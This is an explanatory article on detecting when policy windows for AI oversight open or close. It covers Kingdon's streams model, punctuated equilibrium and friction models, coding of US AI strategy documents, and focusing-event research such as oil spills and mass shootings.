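# Detecting when a policy window for AI oversight is opening or closing

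## What a policy window is and how to tell that one was open

A policy window is a limited period in which a government can adopt a proposal that was stuck before. The term comes from political science. In many fields of legislation, officials leave a subject alone for years, act on it within a few months, and then turn to something else. AI oversight means the laws, regulations and orders through which governments supervise the companies that build and use AI systems. A good bill takes months to draft, and building a coalition behind it usually takes longer. People who can see a window opening can have both ready, and if they see it closing, they know to accept the compromise on offer. Windows also open for loosening rules, so people defending an existing rule need the same warning.

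### Kingdon's three streams

The idea of a policy window comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon wanted to know why officials in Washington take up some subjects and ignore others. According to Mucciaroni's *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*, he based his research on interviews with more than 240 people involved in federal policy, mostly in health and transport. He borrowed his framework from the "garbage can" model, which Cohen, March and Olsen devised in 1972 to describe how universities make decisions. In that model, problems, solutions and people arrive separately, and a decision happens when some of them come together. Kingdon thought the federal government worked in much the same way, and he sorted its activity into three streams.

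The problem stream is the process by which officials come to see a condition as a problem. For example, six per cent unemployment is a condition, and it becomes a problem when someone persuades a person with power that the government should do something about it. Advocates usually point to a worsening indicator, complaints about an existing programme, or a focusing event, which is a sudden, rare and harmful event that the public and officials learn of at about the same time.

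Work in the policy stream is slow. Specialists draft proposals, criticise one another's drafts and recombine the pieces, and they gradually get colleagues used to ideas that sounded odd at first (Kingdon called this softening up). Proposals that survive tend to be technically feasible, affordable, in keeping with the specialists' values, and likely to find a majority. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) adds that the strongest proposals are easy to implement.

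The politics stream includes elections, interest groups, turnover in office and the national mood, meaning what officials believe the public wants or will tolerate. Much of it follows a schedule unrelated to whether a problem is getting worse.

Different people control each stream, and on Kingdon's account the three run largely independently. A policy entrepreneur joins them. This is a person or group that invests effort in a proposal, often before the problem it is later attached to exists, and waits for the chance to have it adopted. Kingdon compared entrepreneurs to "surfers waiting for the big wave", a phrase Cairney and Jones (2016) cite in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* to argue that entrepreneurs can do no more than their surroundings allow. The window is the moment when joining the streams becomes possible. Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer (2022), in *Travelling Far and Wide*,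 add a point that is important for detection, which is that a window can open in the problem stream or the politics stream but never in the policy stream. A new draft bill, however good, therefore can't open a window, though it can change what happens if one opens.

The American tax reform of 1986 shows the parts working together. Tax experts at the Treasury wanted to remove special provisions from the income tax, mainly to make it fairer. In 1981 Congress created generous new loopholes, and the government lost a lot of revenue. By the middle of the decade, a coalition from both parties backed closing the loopholes and using the money to cut everyone's rates. Supporters were by then presenting the Treasury's idea as a solution to several problems, including unfairness, a complicated tax code and distorted markets.

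### Why windows close

Kingdon gave several reasons why policy windows close, which Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows* summarizes. One is that people come to think they have dealt with the problem, whether or not they have. A round of company pledges can be enough for legislators to move on to other business, so a modest result may prevent a larger one.

Windows also close after a failed attempt, because people who have put time and favours into a bill that went nowhere are reluctant to do it again. Others close when the event that opened them drops out of view. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often moves to another problem before anyone has had time to work out a response from scratch, so a solution has to exist beforehand. A window can also close when a key person leaves, such as a committee chair who retires or a minister who changes departments.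 Sometimes it closes because no workable proposal exists, or because so many compete that none emerges as the one to back.

In some respects, it is easier to predict when a policy window will close than when one will open, because openings often depend on accidents. Retirements are public, election dates are known, and anyone can check whether a finished draft exists. According to Cairney and Zahariadis, windows commonly close before anyone has used them.

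### Fixing the outcome in advance

Policy windows are hard to detect because their definition depends on what a government *could* have done, and a possibility that nobody took up leaves no record. When a law passes, every earlier hearing and headline looks like a sign that the window was opening. When no law passes, commentators can cite the same evidence to argue either that the window was never open or that it was open and somebody missed it.

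The solution is to keep two separate records. One lists each sign and the date on which an observer could have seen it. The other contains the outcome, scored on a five-step scale defined before the outcome occurs.

| Step | Outcome | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attention only | News coverage, speeches and official statements, with no formal proceeding |
| 2 | Formal agenda | Legislative hearings on the subject, or bills introduced |
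| 3 | Voluntary commitments | Public pledges by companies that no authority can enforce |
| 4 | Executive action | An order, regulation or directive from a president, minister or agency |
| 5 | Statute | A law that the legislature has passed and that has taken legal effect |

An episode's score is the highest step it reaches before a deadline, which also has to be set beforehand. Without a deadline, a law passed nine years after an accident could count as a success for someone who predicted it the week after the accident. Binding change means a statute, a regulation or an enforceable order, so each episode that reaches step 4 has to be checked for it. An executive order that only asks agencies for reports, for example, is executive action without binding change. If the signs pointed to an open window and no binding change followed, the episode is a false alarm, even if it produced many hearings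 and signed pledges.

Direction is recorded separately from the score, since a statute that overrides stricter state laws scores 5, just as a licensing statute does. Reversals are also recorded separately. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI keeps its score of 4 even though President Trump revoked it in January 2025, because the signing is still evidence that a window was open in 2023. The revocation is evidence of a different window, open in the other direction.

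The scale grades an outcome by its legal form and ignores how strict it is, so a weak statute outranks a strict regulation. The argument for accepting this weakness is that two people reading the same record will agree on whether something is a statute but may disagree on whether it is strict.

The scale also fits a distinction that Herweg and colleagues draw. Kingdon's book dealt with how subjects reach the agenda, roughly step 2. Later scholars treat arrival on the agenda as the opening of a further "decision window", in which an elected leader must build a majority through package deals and concessions. Building a majority takes different work from getting a subject onto the agenda and often involves different people, so there is little reason to expect a sign that predicts hearings to predict laws equally well.

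Signs also differ in how much warning they give. A leading indicator appears before the policy change, early enough to act on. Examples are a focusing event, a coming change of government, and a finished draft with a sponsor. Other signs appear only as the change happens. A scheduled final vote predicts a statute very well, but it gives only a few days' notice, and by then the text is mostly settled. Press coverage can be either kind, since it may rise months ahead of a bill or only because the bill is about to pass. A test that pools signs without recording their lead times will look accurate but won't help anyone who needs time to prepare.

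### What American officials counted as an AI problem, 2016 to 2020

*Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) was an early attempt to read the state of the AI streams from documents. Political scientist Daniel Schiff started with the 66 strategic AI documents that the US government had listed on AI.gov for 2016 to 2020, then dropped a duplicate and two that barely discussed AI. The remaining 63 documents totaled about 2,300 pages and included strategies, technical reports, budget papers, ethical principles and requests for public comment. Schiff went through them paragraph by paragraph, coding for problems, solutions, focusing events, indicators and the general framing of AI, which produced over 4,100 coded paragraphs.

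The codes fell into two main groups. "Traditional" codes covered growth, military strength, research and the supply of skilled workers, while "transformative" codes covered social and ethical issues such as fairness, civil rights and inequality. A third, "hybrid" group covered problems like privacy, safety and trust, which sound ethical but were often discussed by officials as conditions for getting people to adopt AI.

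The ethics frame appeared in 57 of the 63 documents, almost as many as innovation (59) and far more than geopolitics (37). But innovation was the most frequent frame in 40 documents, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in 4. The most common "problem" was the need to realise AI's benefits. The five transformative problems together made up about 16% of problem mentions, and four traditional remedies (cooperation, mostly between government and industry; research and adoption; access to data; workforce training) made up 53% of solution mentions.

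The problem stream was even more lopsided. Nearly 96% of the focusing events and 84% of the indicators that Schiff found were traditional. Only 10 documents contained a transformative focusing event, compared with 40 that contained a traditional one. By 2020 the press had covered wrongful arrests, biased facial recognition, sexist hiring algorithms and crashes of self-driving cars, but almost none of this appeared in the government's papers.

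The 96% figure rests on a broad definition of "focusing event". Schiff's codes included technical advances, adoption by industry and government, expert concerns and games, alongside scandals and disasters. Most of those would not qualify under the stricter definition, which requires an event to be sudden, rare and harmful. By that definition the documents contained hardly any focusing events, which is more informative than the percentage. The documents also mentioned events only 274 times, compared with 4,689 mentions of problems and 5,155 of solutions. Officials wanted to do many things about AI, and shocks played little part in their reasons.

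Schiff's explanations fit Kingdon's criteria for a proposal's survival. Some ethical proposals went further than officials' values allowed, and very few documents suggested changes to taxes or the social safety net. Others lacked a method for putting them into practice. The Commerce Department and its standards agency, NIST, reported in 2019 that people broadly agreed ethics should enter AI standards, but "it is not clear how that should be done". Agencies also narrowed broad aims to fit their usual work. The road safety regulator, for example, could easily take up vehicle safety but had no means of addressing inequality.

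The evidence is limited because one person did all the coding and the documents come mostly from the executive branch, which leaves out hearings, lobbying and private meetings. Schiff allows that scandals may have moved legislators or the public without leaving a trace in agency papers. The series also ends two years before ChatGPT's release. Still, it shows how counting incidents can mislead anyone tracking policy windows. From 2016 to 2020, such a count would have shown a busy problem stream, while the officials writing AI strategy recorded almost none of it. The problems officials take up are therefore a better indicator than the number of incidents.

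Schiff concluded that the policy window was "not yet closed" and that entrepreneurs who could turn ethical concerns into concrete proposals might find a willing audience. That may well have been right, but Schiff named no deadline or outcome, so it is hard to say what event in 2021 or 2022 would have shown the conclusion to be wrong.

### Whether the model can fail

Mucciaroni argues that the model as a whole is also unfalsifiable. An agenda is by definition a list of things that decision-makers regard as problems, so every item on it will have something in the problem stream. The politics stream consists of the people who hold or influence power, and nothing gets serious attention unless they permit it, so the politics will always turn out to have been favourable. Failure to adopt a policy doesn't count against the model either, because windows can close unused.

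Researchers have been slow to fix this. Cairney and Jones note that a scholar can read one book, or a couple of its chapters, and produce a publishable case study without a codebook or hypothesis. They examined 41 articles, mostly from a list that a leading expert on the model had chosen to show it at its best, and found that few engaged seriously with wider theory. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the model's main texts, of which 334 applied it. They also describe a newer effort to agree on hypotheses and test them. As of 2025, the organisers of a panel at the International Public Policy Association were still asking for standard definitions and measures.

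A version of the policy window idea that evidence could disprove is possible, and most of its parts already exist. Herweg and colleagues set out the conditions for each stream to be ready. Policymakers must see a problem that deserves attention, a viable proposal must be available, and at least one elected leader must actively back it and be willing to look for a majority. An observer can check all three conditions before knowing the result, and two different predictions follow from them.

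One prediction is that binding change requires all three streams to be ready, which is how Mucciaroni reads Kingdon. A single binding change made while one stream was plainly not ready would refute it, provided someone had assessed the streams beforehand. Hemesath and Wenzelburger (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, suspect that such cases exist. They argue that when a shock arrives and knowledge is scarce, governments sometimes act without a worked-out proposal and fall back on rules of thumb such as the precautionary principle. So far this is a theoretical argument, illustrated with an imaginary coastal city facing a sudden rise in sea level. It is plausible for AI, where officials often know little about the systems. If it holds, binding change is less likely without a finished bill but still possible.

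The other prediction is about rates, and it is closer to how Hemesath and Wenzelburger state the model's core claim, that change is *more probable* when someone joins the streams in an open window. No single case can refute that. To test it, a forecaster would have to predict something like "binding change within twelve months is at least twice as likely when all three streams are ready as when one is not", and then score every period, including those in which nobody was talking about windows. If the two rates came out about equal over a few dozen periods, the model would have failed. AI policy does not yet offer that many, so any test on AI alone will be weak, and evidence from other fields is also needed.

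Readings from the three streams may also overlap. Mucciaroni doubts that the streams are independent, and the tax example supports that doubt, since the 1981 loopholes both worsened the problem and helped create the coalition that wanted to solve it. Herweg and colleagues reply that independence is a conceptual device, and that the streams need only flow as if they were separate. That may be enough for describing how a law came about, but not for forecasting, because three signs with a common cause provide little more evidence than one.

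Mucciaroni does credit the model with explaining when agendas change better than it explains how or why, and timing is what someone watching for a window wants to know. But the model mostly leaves out slow-moving factors, such as institutions, political culture and the legacy of old decisions, which largely determine how often a government acts on a subject at all. So a sign that doubles the odds of a statute still leaves one unlikely if the starting chance is one in a hundred, but makes one a serious possibility if it is one in four.

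## Why policy stays still and then jumps

Kingdon's model deals mostly with the moment of change and less with the long quiet before it. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain both in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). According to their theory, punctuated equilibrium, policy on most subjects hardly moves for years or decades and then changes in a few large jumps, and the same institutions cause both. They took the name from evolutionary biology, where it describes species that change little for a long time and then change quickly. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), their proposal for the book, they planned to follow eight issues across the twentieth century, including nuclear power, pesticides, smoking and car safety, using news indexes, congressional records and directories of associations.

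### How a policy monopoly forms and breaks

Congress and the president can deal with only a few subjects at a time, so they leave the rest to specialists, typically an agency, some committees, and the companies and groups with a stake. When one interest dominates such a group, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, call it a policy monopoly. It has two parts, the institutions responsible for the subject and a policy image, which is a simple and favourable idea of what the policy is for. As long as outsiders accept the image, they have little reason to get involved. Complaints lead to small adjustments, and a push from one side usually brings a push back from the other. Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, compare this negative feedback to a thermostat, which turns up the heat when the temperature falls.

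Nuclear power is their main example. In the 1950s Americans expected it to make electricity "too cheap to meter" and associated it with progress and technical expertise. Cairney (2011), in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, describes how public attention fell once the government had committed itself to the technology, and the Atomic Energy Commission, certain congressional committees and industry experts handled the details.

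From the late 1960s, environmental groups, local activists and some nuclear scientists began to raise safety concerns, which they pressed at the public hearings the Commission held before licensing a reactor. More congressional committees became involved, and their members grew more critical. A 1969 environmental law gave groups better access to the courts, and judges applied it to licences the Commission had already granted. State and local governments used planning laws to hold up construction. During the 1970s, critical articles about nuclear power began to outnumber favourable ones.

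Baumgartner and Jones call the search for a more sympathetic decision-maker venue shopping. It works partly because each success makes the next one easier. After one court or committee treats nuclear reactors as a danger, officials elsewhere can do so with less risk, and the newcomers raise complaints that the specialists had kept out. During this positive feedback, a small event can have large effects.

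The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 fixed the new image in the public's mind. But by Cairney's account, nobody had commissioned a new American plant since 1977. The industry had therefore stopped expanding before the accident, and anyone who waited for a disaster as the sign of change would have been about a decade behind the scientists and activists. Pesticide policy changed on a similar timetable. Two large insect-eradication campaigns failed badly in 1957, the food regulator banned the sale of a contaminated crop in 1959, and by the late 1960s environmental groups had support in Congress, the courts and several agencies.

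Moving to a new venue can also backfire. Baumgartner and colleagues cite research on European immigration policy, in which migrants' rights organisations won cases in national courts, but their opponents then weakened those victories by going to the European Union.

Waves of enthusiasm can also produce jumps. The nuclear monopoly began in one, when the government wanted to promote a new technology and built institutions to do it. The public took about twenty years to turn against nuclear power, and by then the policy was difficult to reverse.

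### The friction model

A policy monopoly is only one source of resistance to change. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003), in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, extended the argument to any institution in which acting takes effort. Members have to notice a problem, gather information about it and reach agreement. In American lawmaking, agreement is the hardest step because both chambers and normally the president must consent. Jones and colleagues call the combined effect of these obstacles friction.

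In an institution without friction, the change in policy, *R*, is proportional to the signal from outside, *S*:

*R* = β*S*

Here β is the benefit that the institution derives from the information, a number below 1. With a cost of acting, *C*, the equation becomes:

*R* = β*S* − *C*

The response is zero until β*S* exceeds *C*. If β is 0.5 and *C* is 4, a signal of 6 produces no response, because β*S* is only 3. A signal of 10 produces a response of 1.

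The equation explains why institutions ignore weak signals, but it doesn't produce a jump, because the response of 1 is smaller than the 5 that a frictionless institution would give. A jump requires unanswered pressure to accumulate. Jones and colleagues compare this to an earthquake, in which friction holds two plates together while strain builds, until the plates slip and release it suddenly.

Suppose that committees hold hearings in any year when unanswered pressure reaches 4, and that Congress passes a law addressing all of that pressure when it reaches 12.

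| Year | New pressure | Unanswered total | Hearings | Change in the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | No | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | No | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | Yes | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | Yes | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 9 | Yes | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 13 | Yes | 13 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | No | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 3 | No | 0 |

Only 4 of the 13 units of pressure arrived in year 6, and the same 4 in year 1 would have led to hearings but no law. So the size of a shock doesn't predict its effect well unless one also knows how much pressure had already built up. Journalists would probably still credit the law to whatever happened in year 6.

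Congress substantially amended Social Security, the American public pension system, in 1939 and then made only two very minor changes before 1950. In those years, Presidents Roosevelt and Truman both urged reform, advisory commissions recommended it, and committees in both chambers held hearings and reported bills. The 1950 law then raised benefits by 77 per cent and greatly widened coverage. Real spending on the programme grew 3 per cent in the fiscal year before the change, then 25 per cent and 37 per cent in the next two.

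Members of Congress introduced 54 Social Security bills in 1941 but only 17 in 1943, and reform did not come until 1950. The 1941 figure could have been mistaken for a sign that reform was close, and the later fall for a sign that the window was closing for good. The table's running total leaves out these rises and falls in attention, so real pressure is harder to read than the total makes it look.

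### Measuring the jumps

Researchers can't observe friction directly, so they look for the pattern of changes it should produce. The usual measure is kurtosis, which indicates how much of the variation comes from rare, extreme values. It is the average of the fourth powers of the values' distances from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A normal distribution, the bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3.

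Suppose a policy has twenty yearly changes, of which eighteen are 0, one is +10 and one is −10. The mean is 0, the variance is (100 + 100)/20 = 10, and the average fourth power is (10,000 + 10,000)/20 = 1,000, so the kurtosis is 1,000/10² = 10. If the policy had instead moved by about 3.2 every year, up in half the years and down in the other half, the variance would still be 10, but the kurtosis would be 1. In the friction example, the kurtosis is 2.5 for the yearly amounts of new pressure and 6.1 for the yearly changes in the law, so friction alone turned fairly even pressure into punctuated changes in the law.

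Jones and colleagues applied the measure to American data built from more than 300,000 observations. For hearings, laws, executive orders and news stories, they counted the items in each of 19 subject areas every year and calculated the percentage change from the year before. For budgets, they used the dollars Congress authorised, adjusted for inflation. They also fitted a curve to each series to see how quickly the number of cases falls as changes get larger. In the last column below, a figure closer to zero means more very large increases.

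| Series | Period | Kurtosis | Slope for increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* stories | 1946–94 | 10.2 | −0.885 |
| Senate hearings | 1946–99 | 28.4 | −0.647 |
| House hearings | 1946–99 | 29.3 | −0.575 |
| Executive orders | 1945–2000 | 9.8 | −0.507 |
| Statutes | 1948–98 | 23.8 | −0.448 |
| Federal spending (outlays) | 1800–1994 | 59.6 | different curve |
| Spending authorised by Congress | 1947–2000 | 85.3 | different curve |

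Every series has a kurtosis above 3. Budgets are the most extreme, and the heavier-tailed Pareto distribution fits them better. Elections and the stock market, where nobody has to negotiate an agreement, range from 3.7 to 7.6. This is broadly what the friction model predicts.

The order within the lawmaking process is less clear because it depends on the measure. Measured by slope, statutes are more punctuated than hearings, and hearings more than news coverage, as the theory predicts. Measured by kurtosis, hearings are more punctuated than statutes, and executive orders are less punctuated than news stories. Jones and colleagues put more trust in the slopes because a few extreme values can dominate a kurtosis figure (they had already removed changes above 1,000 per cent for this reason). That is a fair argument, but Baumgartner and colleagues state without qualification in their 2006 review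 that hearings are less punctuated than laws, which the raw kurtosis figures contradict.

Baumgartner et al. (2009) compared the United States, Belgium and Denmark and found in each that kurtosis rises as decisions become harder to make. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones et al., 2009) found many tiny budget changes and a few very large ones in a range of Western democracies, both parliamentary and presidential. Local budgets were less punctuated than national ones, and differences between countries matched differences in their formal institutions.

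### What an observer should expect

If the theory is right, policy that hasn't changed for ten years may be under no pressure or a great deal, and the policy record alone isn't enough to tell which. The nuclear case suggests other signs to look for. An observer in the early 1970s could have tracked the share of press articles that were critical and the numbers of committees holding hearings on reactors, scientists disagreeing in public, lawsuits, and planning disputes. All of these changed while the government was still officially committed to nuclear power.

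Hearings should come before statutes, since they are easier to arrange. The kurtosis studies don't show how long before, because they compare whole distributions and don't follow individual subjects from a hearing to a law. The gap varies widely between cases. Hearings on Social Security went on for most of a decade before reform. On crime, press coverage, hearings and the share of Americans naming it as the country's most important problem all rose together in the late 1960s. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Hearings on AI therefore show that the subject has enough attention to get past the easier stage, but they are weak evidence of how close it is to a statute.

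Budgets give a rough idea of how rare jumps are. Cairney reports that 75 of about 3,300 yearly changes in American spending categories were increases of more than 160 per cent, where a normal curve would produce 15 to 20 outliers. That is one such jump per category every four decades or so. Small programmes probably account for more than their share, because small budgets can more easily grow by that much. Rates from the 1950s or 1970s may be too high for the present Congress. *Measuring the Stasis* argues, using kurtosis scores for the federal budget and public laws, that rising party polarisation has made the quiet periods longer and the jumps rarer.

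The theory is less useful for predicting whether a jump will loosen or tighten rules. Jones and colleagues found that increases came in larger jumps than reductions, and they suggest that governments rush into new fields and leave old ones cautiously. For hearings and laws, though, the difference appears only when each subject's count is compared with its own previous count. Increases and reductions look about the same when measured by each subject's share of the total. A count of laws also includes those that loosen rules. The finding may therefore not mean that AI rules would be introduced suddenly and removed gradually.

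### Objections and replies

Many critics of punctuated equilibrium theory focus on how well it predicts. Shockley, in *Policy Entrepreneurship and Policy Change*, starts from Karl Popper's standard that the better theory tells us more and can be tested more severely by observation. Punctuated equilibrium does badly by this standard if it has to predict what will happen to a particular policy in a particular year. Baumgartner and colleagues agree that they "cannot foresee the timing or the outcomes of the punctuations". They reply that a model of gradual change is accurate only until the next jump, and that a theory covering both gradual change and jumps describes politics better even though it predicts individual policies worse. They do expect the overall pattern to hold, with a jump under way somewhere in government almost all the time.

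Earthquake science has the same limitation, but it still helps people decide how strongly to build. The limitation matters more to someone deciding when to introduce a bill. *Point Predictions and the Punctuated Equilibrium Theory* (Hegelich, Fraune and Knollmann, 2015) uses data mining to try to derive specific predictions from the theory, with American nuclear policy as a proof of concept. Nuclear policy has decades of records, which a newer subject lacks.

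There is also a dispute about what the statistics prove. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that bandwagons and fads, in which officials copy one another, produce the same long quiet periods and sudden jumps as friction, and that their method can't separate the two. If friction is the cause, an observer should estimate how much unanswered pressure has built up, but if officials are copying one another, the observer should watch whether one state or agency has moved and others are starting to follow. The American tobacco settlement looks more like copying, since Baumgartner and Jones trace it to legal theories that Mississippi's attorney general promoted and others took up.

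Jones later helped correct part of the statistical work. In *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020) warn that the graphs researchers commonly use to show that budget changes follow a power law (the family that includes the Pareto distribution) can mislead. Their warning is about which curve fits best, and budget changes that don't follow a power law can still be far from normally distributed.

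Another worry is that the original case studies were chosen because they contained dramatic reversals. Baumgartner and Jones responded with the Policy Agendas Project, a database that sorts American hearings, laws, news stories and budgets by subject over about half a century, whether or not anything dramatic happened. According to Cairney, they cite about 400,000 observations from it. This largely meets the objection, but Baumgartner and colleagues admit that the theory became vaguer as it grew to cover all government decisions, and that the broader version is more a framework than a theory. The early account made claims about who controlled a subject and what image protected it. Someone could check these claims in a single case, so they are more useful for detecting a window than a distribution of policy changes.

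Carter and Jacobs conclude in *Explaining Radical Policy Change* that a window can also stay open far longer than either theory assumes. They combined Kingdon's streams with changes of image and venue to explain British climate and energy policy from 2006 to 2010. Someone who gives up when the first burst of news ends could therefore be giving up too early.

### The theory and AI policy

It isn't clear that AI has had a policy monopoly to break. Innovation was the dominant image in the federal strategy papers that Schiff coded for 2016 to 2020, but no single agency or committee controlled AI policy the way the Atomic Energy Commission and its committees controlled nuclear power. Schiff describes AI policy in that period as still at the agenda-setting stage. The closer parallel may be nuclear power in the 1940s, when enthusiasm for the technology led the government to build the institutions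 that later protected it. If so, the first big jump in AI policy could be toward promoting the technology.

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, asks whether the public affects officials' choice among the competing economic, geopolitical and ethical images of AI. Schiff's time-series work on the American AI agenda finds signs that public discussion of AI in general, or of its economic side, moves policymakers' attention, but finds no special public role in drawing attention to its ethical side. This is discouraging for anyone who expects the ethical image to spread from the public to officials, as the image of dangerous reactors did.

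By mid-2025 the geopolitical image of AI was ahead in Congress, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), which reported that the race with China had become members' dominant concern about AI and that state regulation had become a major battleground. A witness from R Street, a free-market think tank, testified at three House hearings in about three months, covering competition with China, federal and state regulation of algorithms, and the government's own use of AI. Under the theory, this kind of spread across committees is a sign to look for, though the image that spread with the subject favoured speed over restraint. R Street is a participant in the debate, so its account of the mood in Congress needs checking against the hearing records.

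Other researchers are beginning to study AI policy quantitatively. On the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* podcast, Heonuk Ha describes a boom in congressional AI bills, and Chinnu Parinandi describes how party control and institutional capacity affect which AI laws states adopt. Both call it early days. *Who sets the AI Agenda*, a 2026 conference paper, uses software that groups texts by topic to compare how presidents and Congress discuss AI governance. All of this work concerns attention and agendas, whereas testing whether AI policy is punctuated would require a long series of policy changes.

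The record of federal AI laws is still too short to show kurtosis as high as the 23.8 that Jones and colleagues found for statutes. The kurtosis of *n* values can't exceed (*n*² − 3*n* + 3)/(*n* − 1), which is what one jump among otherwise identical values would give. Yearly counts from 2016 to 2026 provide ten changes, so their kurtosis can't be higher than about 8.1, however large the jump. Reaching 23.8 would take at least 26 yearly changes. A percentage change is also undefined when the previous year's count was zero, which is common for a new subject. Researchers could pool the American states to get more data, as the budget studies pool spending categories, but states copy one another's AI bills, so fifty states passing similar laws would provide much less evidence than fifty independent decisions.

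## Incidents as triggers

Accidents and scandals are usually the first signs of a policy window that people notice, because they happen on a known date and fill the news. Under the friction model, though, a shock may supply only the last part of the pressure behind a law, and many shocks lead to no law. Political scientists have studied which events change policy and what must happen between the event and the law.

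### What counts as a focusing event

Kingdon defined focusing events loosely. *During Disaster* (2021) recounts that he included crises and disasters, symbols that catch on, and policymakers' personal experiences, so a senator's illness could count. The political scientist Thomas Birkland, who co-wrote that article, proposed a stricter definition in 1997. Under it, a potential focusing event is sudden and rare, does harm mostly to one place or community of interest, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. An event that has done little harm can also qualify if people can reasonably see it as a sign of greater harm to come.

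The timing condition matters because officials and companies who learn of a problem before the public does can prepare an explanation or deal with it quietly. They get no such head start on a plane crash, which helps outsiders who have been trying for years to be heard.

Because Birkland's definition includes the word "potential", an observer can apply it on the day of the event, without waiting to see whether a law follows. In a 2018 workshop paper for the International Public Policy Association, Birkland argued that Kingdon's original idea was too broad and that other scholars had kept only part of it, a sudden event that "bowls over everything on the agenda".

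### From the event to a law

In Birkland's account, news coverage of an event draws groups into a debate over what caused the harm, and lawmakers may then act on the explanation that wins. All of this happened after the wreck of the *Exxon Valdez*.

The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska on 24 March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Television showed oiled seabirds and blackened beaches for weeks. Environmental groups and Alaskan fishing communities demanded action, and the oil and shipping companies defended themselves. Much of the early coverage was about the captain, who had been drinking, and if he was the cause, the remedy was to punish him. Environmental groups blamed single-hulled tankers and a clean-up plan that hadn't worked, and fixing those required legislation.

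Congress had been arguing about liability for oil spills since the mid-1970s, partly because House bills would have preempted stricter state laws and some senators from coastal states refused to accept that. After the Exxon Valdez spill in 1989, the supporters of preemption gave way. The Oil Pollution Act of August 1990 required double hulls on new tankers and left the states' liability laws in place.

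Birkland's theory puts a lot of weight on interest groups. *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland measured attention through news coverage and congressional hearings, and looked at who testified and what they wanted.

| Type of event | Who mobilised | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes | Local officials and members of Congress from the damaged area | Relief money, with little change in policy |
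| Earthquakes | Scientists and engineers | A federal research and preparedness programme, from 1977 |
| Oil spills | Environmental groups against oil and shipping companies | Deadlock until 1989, then the 1990 act |
| Nuclear accidents | Organised opponents against an organised industry | A long dispute, and no new statute on the scale of the 1990 act |

Hurricanes do enormous damage, but nobody campaigns about them between storms. Representatives of the damaged states ask for money and usually get it, and Congress moves on. The political scientist Peter May called subjects like this "policies without publics". After an event, someone has to explain it to officials, draft a bill, and ask the committee six months later, when reporters have left, why nothing has happened. If no group exists to do this, the attention fades before anyone can use it.

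Groups on both sides can also reach a stalemate, as they did after Three Mile Island. The evidence is thin, because Three Mile Island was the only major accident at an American commercial reactor in the period and the four fields differ in other ways, including who pays for the remedy. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, a later review that Birkland co-wrote, argues more cautiously that events work differently at different times and in different fields, and that some don't work as focusing events at all.

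### Mass shootings and the direction of change

American gun policy provides a better test, because it has many similar events, fifty legislatures and a full record of bills. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, studied 169 mass shootings between 1989 and 2014. Each killed at least four people, three or more of whom had no family or romantic tie to the attacker, and had nothing to do with gangs or other crime. They collected all 20,409 gun bills that state legislators introduced from 1990 to 2014, of which 3,199 became law.

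Their design compares a state's gun bills before and after a shooting with the bills of other states over the same years. The timing and location of mass shootings are close to random, so a difference is probably an effect of the shooting. The model is:

*E*[*y*] = exp(*α* + *λ* + *δt* + *β* × *shooting* + *γX*)

Here *y* is the number of bills or laws in one state in one year, *α* is that state's usual level, *λ* is the effect of whatever happened nationwide that year, and *δt* is the state's own trend. *X* stands for other factors, such as unemployment. *Shooting* is 1 if the state had a mass shooting the year before and 0 otherwise. A *β* of 0.14 means about 15 per cent more bills, since exp(0.14) is 1.15.

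A mass shooting led to 15 per cent more gun bills the following year, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state, and each additional death added 2.3 per cent. Mass shootings cause about 0.13 per cent of American gun deaths. By a rough estimate, one death in a mass shooting had the same effect on bills as about 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides. An index of total harm would therefore have predicted legislative activity poorly.

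However, bills are only step 2 on the outcome scale. About one gun bill in six became law in these years, so at that rate 2.4 extra bills would produce around 0.4 of a law. The measured rise in laws of all kinds was 9 per cent, about a quarter of a law per state, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no increase.

The clearest effect on laws was in states with Republican legislatures, where a mass shooting increased the number of laws *loosening* gun restrictions by 115 per cent. Luca and colleagues found no significant effect on laws that tightened restrictions, or on enacted laws under Democratic legislatures. The exception was shootings that killed ten or more people, after which both parties passed more tightening laws, but this finding rests on only 11 cases.

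Parties may legislate on subjects where voters trust them. Gun-rights supporters also appear to have been much better organised than gun-control groups, which had less than a tenth of the National Rifle Association's membership. After the 2018 shooting at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School, Florida tightened some rules, but the next year it also let teachers carry guns in schools. The shooting drew attention to gun policy, but the people in power already had their own view of the cause.

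The direction result rests on only 37 per cent of the laws. Two people coded each law from a summary without knowing its state or date, and they agreed only 52 per cent of the time. Luca and colleagues kept the laws that both coders marked as tightening or both marked as loosening. The design also can't detect a response that happened in every state at once, since the *λ* term absorbs it.

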